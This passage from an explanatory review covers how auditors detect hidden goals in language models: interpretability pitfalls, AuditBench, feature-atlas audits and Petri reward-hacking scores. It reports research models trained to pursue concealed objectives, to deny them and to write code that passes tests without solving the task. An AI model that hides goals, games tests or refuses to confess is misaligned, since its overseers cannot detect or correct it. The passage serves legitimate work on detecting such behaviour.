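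As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, which learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

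*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a flexible search can easily find an algorithm in a network that doesn't use it. Researchers often train a map that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. They then swap activations between runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task can pass this test for any algorithm that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can still produce every possible output.

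They also trained such maps on language models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. With complicated maps, the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Linear maps therefore avoid the problem, but they can miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly.

An auditor who trains a map to find "favour the wealthy" in the ticket sorter should choose the type of map in advance and also try it on an untrained copy of the network. If it fits equally well there, the match is not evidence of what the sorter learned. Explanations that pass this check can still predict different behaviour on untested inputs, and the best way to choose between them is to run the sorter on those inputs.

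Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts and controls behaviour. Such an explanation may be enough to measure reliance, since the drop of 8 in the toy network is the same whatever we call the first layer's output. To claim that the network pursues a forbidden goal, we would also need to know whether that output represents wealth or, for example, the chance that a customer will renew.

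### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers test whether auditors can recognise a hidden goal by deliberately training one into a model. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

An exercise like this can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore use an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or scepticism about AI regulation. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess.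 The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else began, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
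| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that look inside helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, the internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

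Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the investigator didn't use it. One model habitually wrote code that passed a fixed set of tests without solving the problem. An internal tool found features related to the formats of programming competitions, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have done better, so these results probably understate what the tools can do.

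Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, report more impressive results with a different approach. They trained a shared dictionary of internal features on four models, used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth, and built a second dictionary from what the first couldn't reconstruct. They then planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending ancient astronomy, and inserting praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six of their comparison runs. In one of the two models, they also tried two existing methods, which ranked the feature 12th and 9th.

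When Wu and Che suppressed the six most relevant directions while the model was writing, the planted behaviour fell from 100 percent of answers to zero for every objective in both models. Suppressing several directions together also makes it less likely that a redundant one will keep the behaviour going. But they ranked the directions by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that didn't, so they had to know the objective beforehand. Ordinary prompts produced no planted behaviour before or after suppression, but this doesn't show whether suppression made the answers worse. Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic, and they present the method as a diagnostic test.

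Automated auditors' scores also depend on the material they are given. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking with Petri, in which one model invents a scenario, a second responds and other models grade the result. Reward hacking here means improper workarounds for impossible coding tasks, scored from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Two other pairs already scored near the minimum.

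Giving the auditor transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark raised the scores of all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone had most of the same effect, so the auditor probably learned more about how to set up the temptation than about this particular model. Neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours tested. A company that compares two versions of its ticket sorter should give the auditor the same material both times, or a difference in scores may come from the material rather than the sorter.

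### Why success on planted goals may not carry over

Researchers usually plant a goal through a short, narrow course of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, which may make the goal easier to find than one that develops gradually. Detection also depends heavily on how the goal was planted. In AuditBench, the investigator's success rate, averaged over all tools, was 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type, if either, resembles a frontier model with a goal of its own.

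Planted goals also tend to be unlike anything the model is supposed to do. Praise for a fictional dessert, for example, has its own vocabulary and is easy to recognise. But if the ticket sorter came to favour the wealthy because they renew their contracts more often, the forbidden goal would share most of its computation with a permitted one. Wu and Che's method also treats anything the reference models have in common as normal, so if reinforcement learning made all of them seek reward, reward-seeking might not stand out in the model under audit.

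Planted goals could also be harder to find in one respect. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and a model that acquired its goal by accident might not have had that training. A more realistic test would put a model through ordinary training with a reward that a forbidden goal happens to serve, then switch proxies to confirm that the model had developed the goal. Auditors who did not know the result could then look for the goal. This would take longer and might not produce the goal, but any goal it did produce would have developed in the way that worries auditors.

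### What an audit of a frontier model would require

Patching requires reading and changing a model's activations. Developers can do this with their own models, and outsiders can with open-weight models. For other models, outsiders need the developer's cooperation. With only a chat interface, they can edit inputs and compare outputs, which measures how much the model relies on the edited information but not the path that information takes inside the model.

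An auditor also needs a list of candidate goals, and can't test for a goal missing from it, because a path-specific effect is always an effect of some named variable. Some candidates come from company policy, such as wealth in the ticket case. Automated investigators can suggest others, but the best tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42 percent of runs, even with ten guesses.

The auditor then needs a way to vary each candidate while holding the others fixed. Beliefs about a grader are even harder to vary than the free text of a ticket. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on opposite beliefs, but this gives the copies different weights, so an activation from one may not mean the same thing in the other. The auditor could instead describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, which keeps a single set of weights and allows ordinary patching, but the model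 may recognise the prompt as a test.

Joint tests exist for both kinds of redundancy. An auditor can change a group of input fields together, and can use Gong and colleagues' method to find internal backups. Gong and colleagues also used the method to complete partial explanations of eight models other than GPT-2. In all eight, it did better than adding the same number of components at random.

Available compute limits how thorough this analysis can be. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that each layer and position an auditor patches needs its own full run of the model. Suppose a frontier model has 100 layers with 100 attention heads each, and the auditor has 1,000 pairs of records. Patching every head separately takes 10 million runs, and patching every pair of heads takes about 50 billion. Gong and colleagues' method would need about 20 million, because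 it ablates each head twice. Testing every path is infeasible. The toy network has four paths from input to output, and each further layer of the same kind doubles the number, so 100 layers would have more than 10³⁰.

Auditors can avoid most of this work by patching whole layers first and then patching the parts of only those layers that matter, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends. They can also estimate the effects of patches from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. In Gong and colleagues' tests, a gradient estimate made only on the intact model was poor at finding backups, but comparing estimates from before and after removing the main heads worked almost as well as the full method. However, researchers had already identified those main heads in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads. In a frontier model, the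 auditor would have to find them first.
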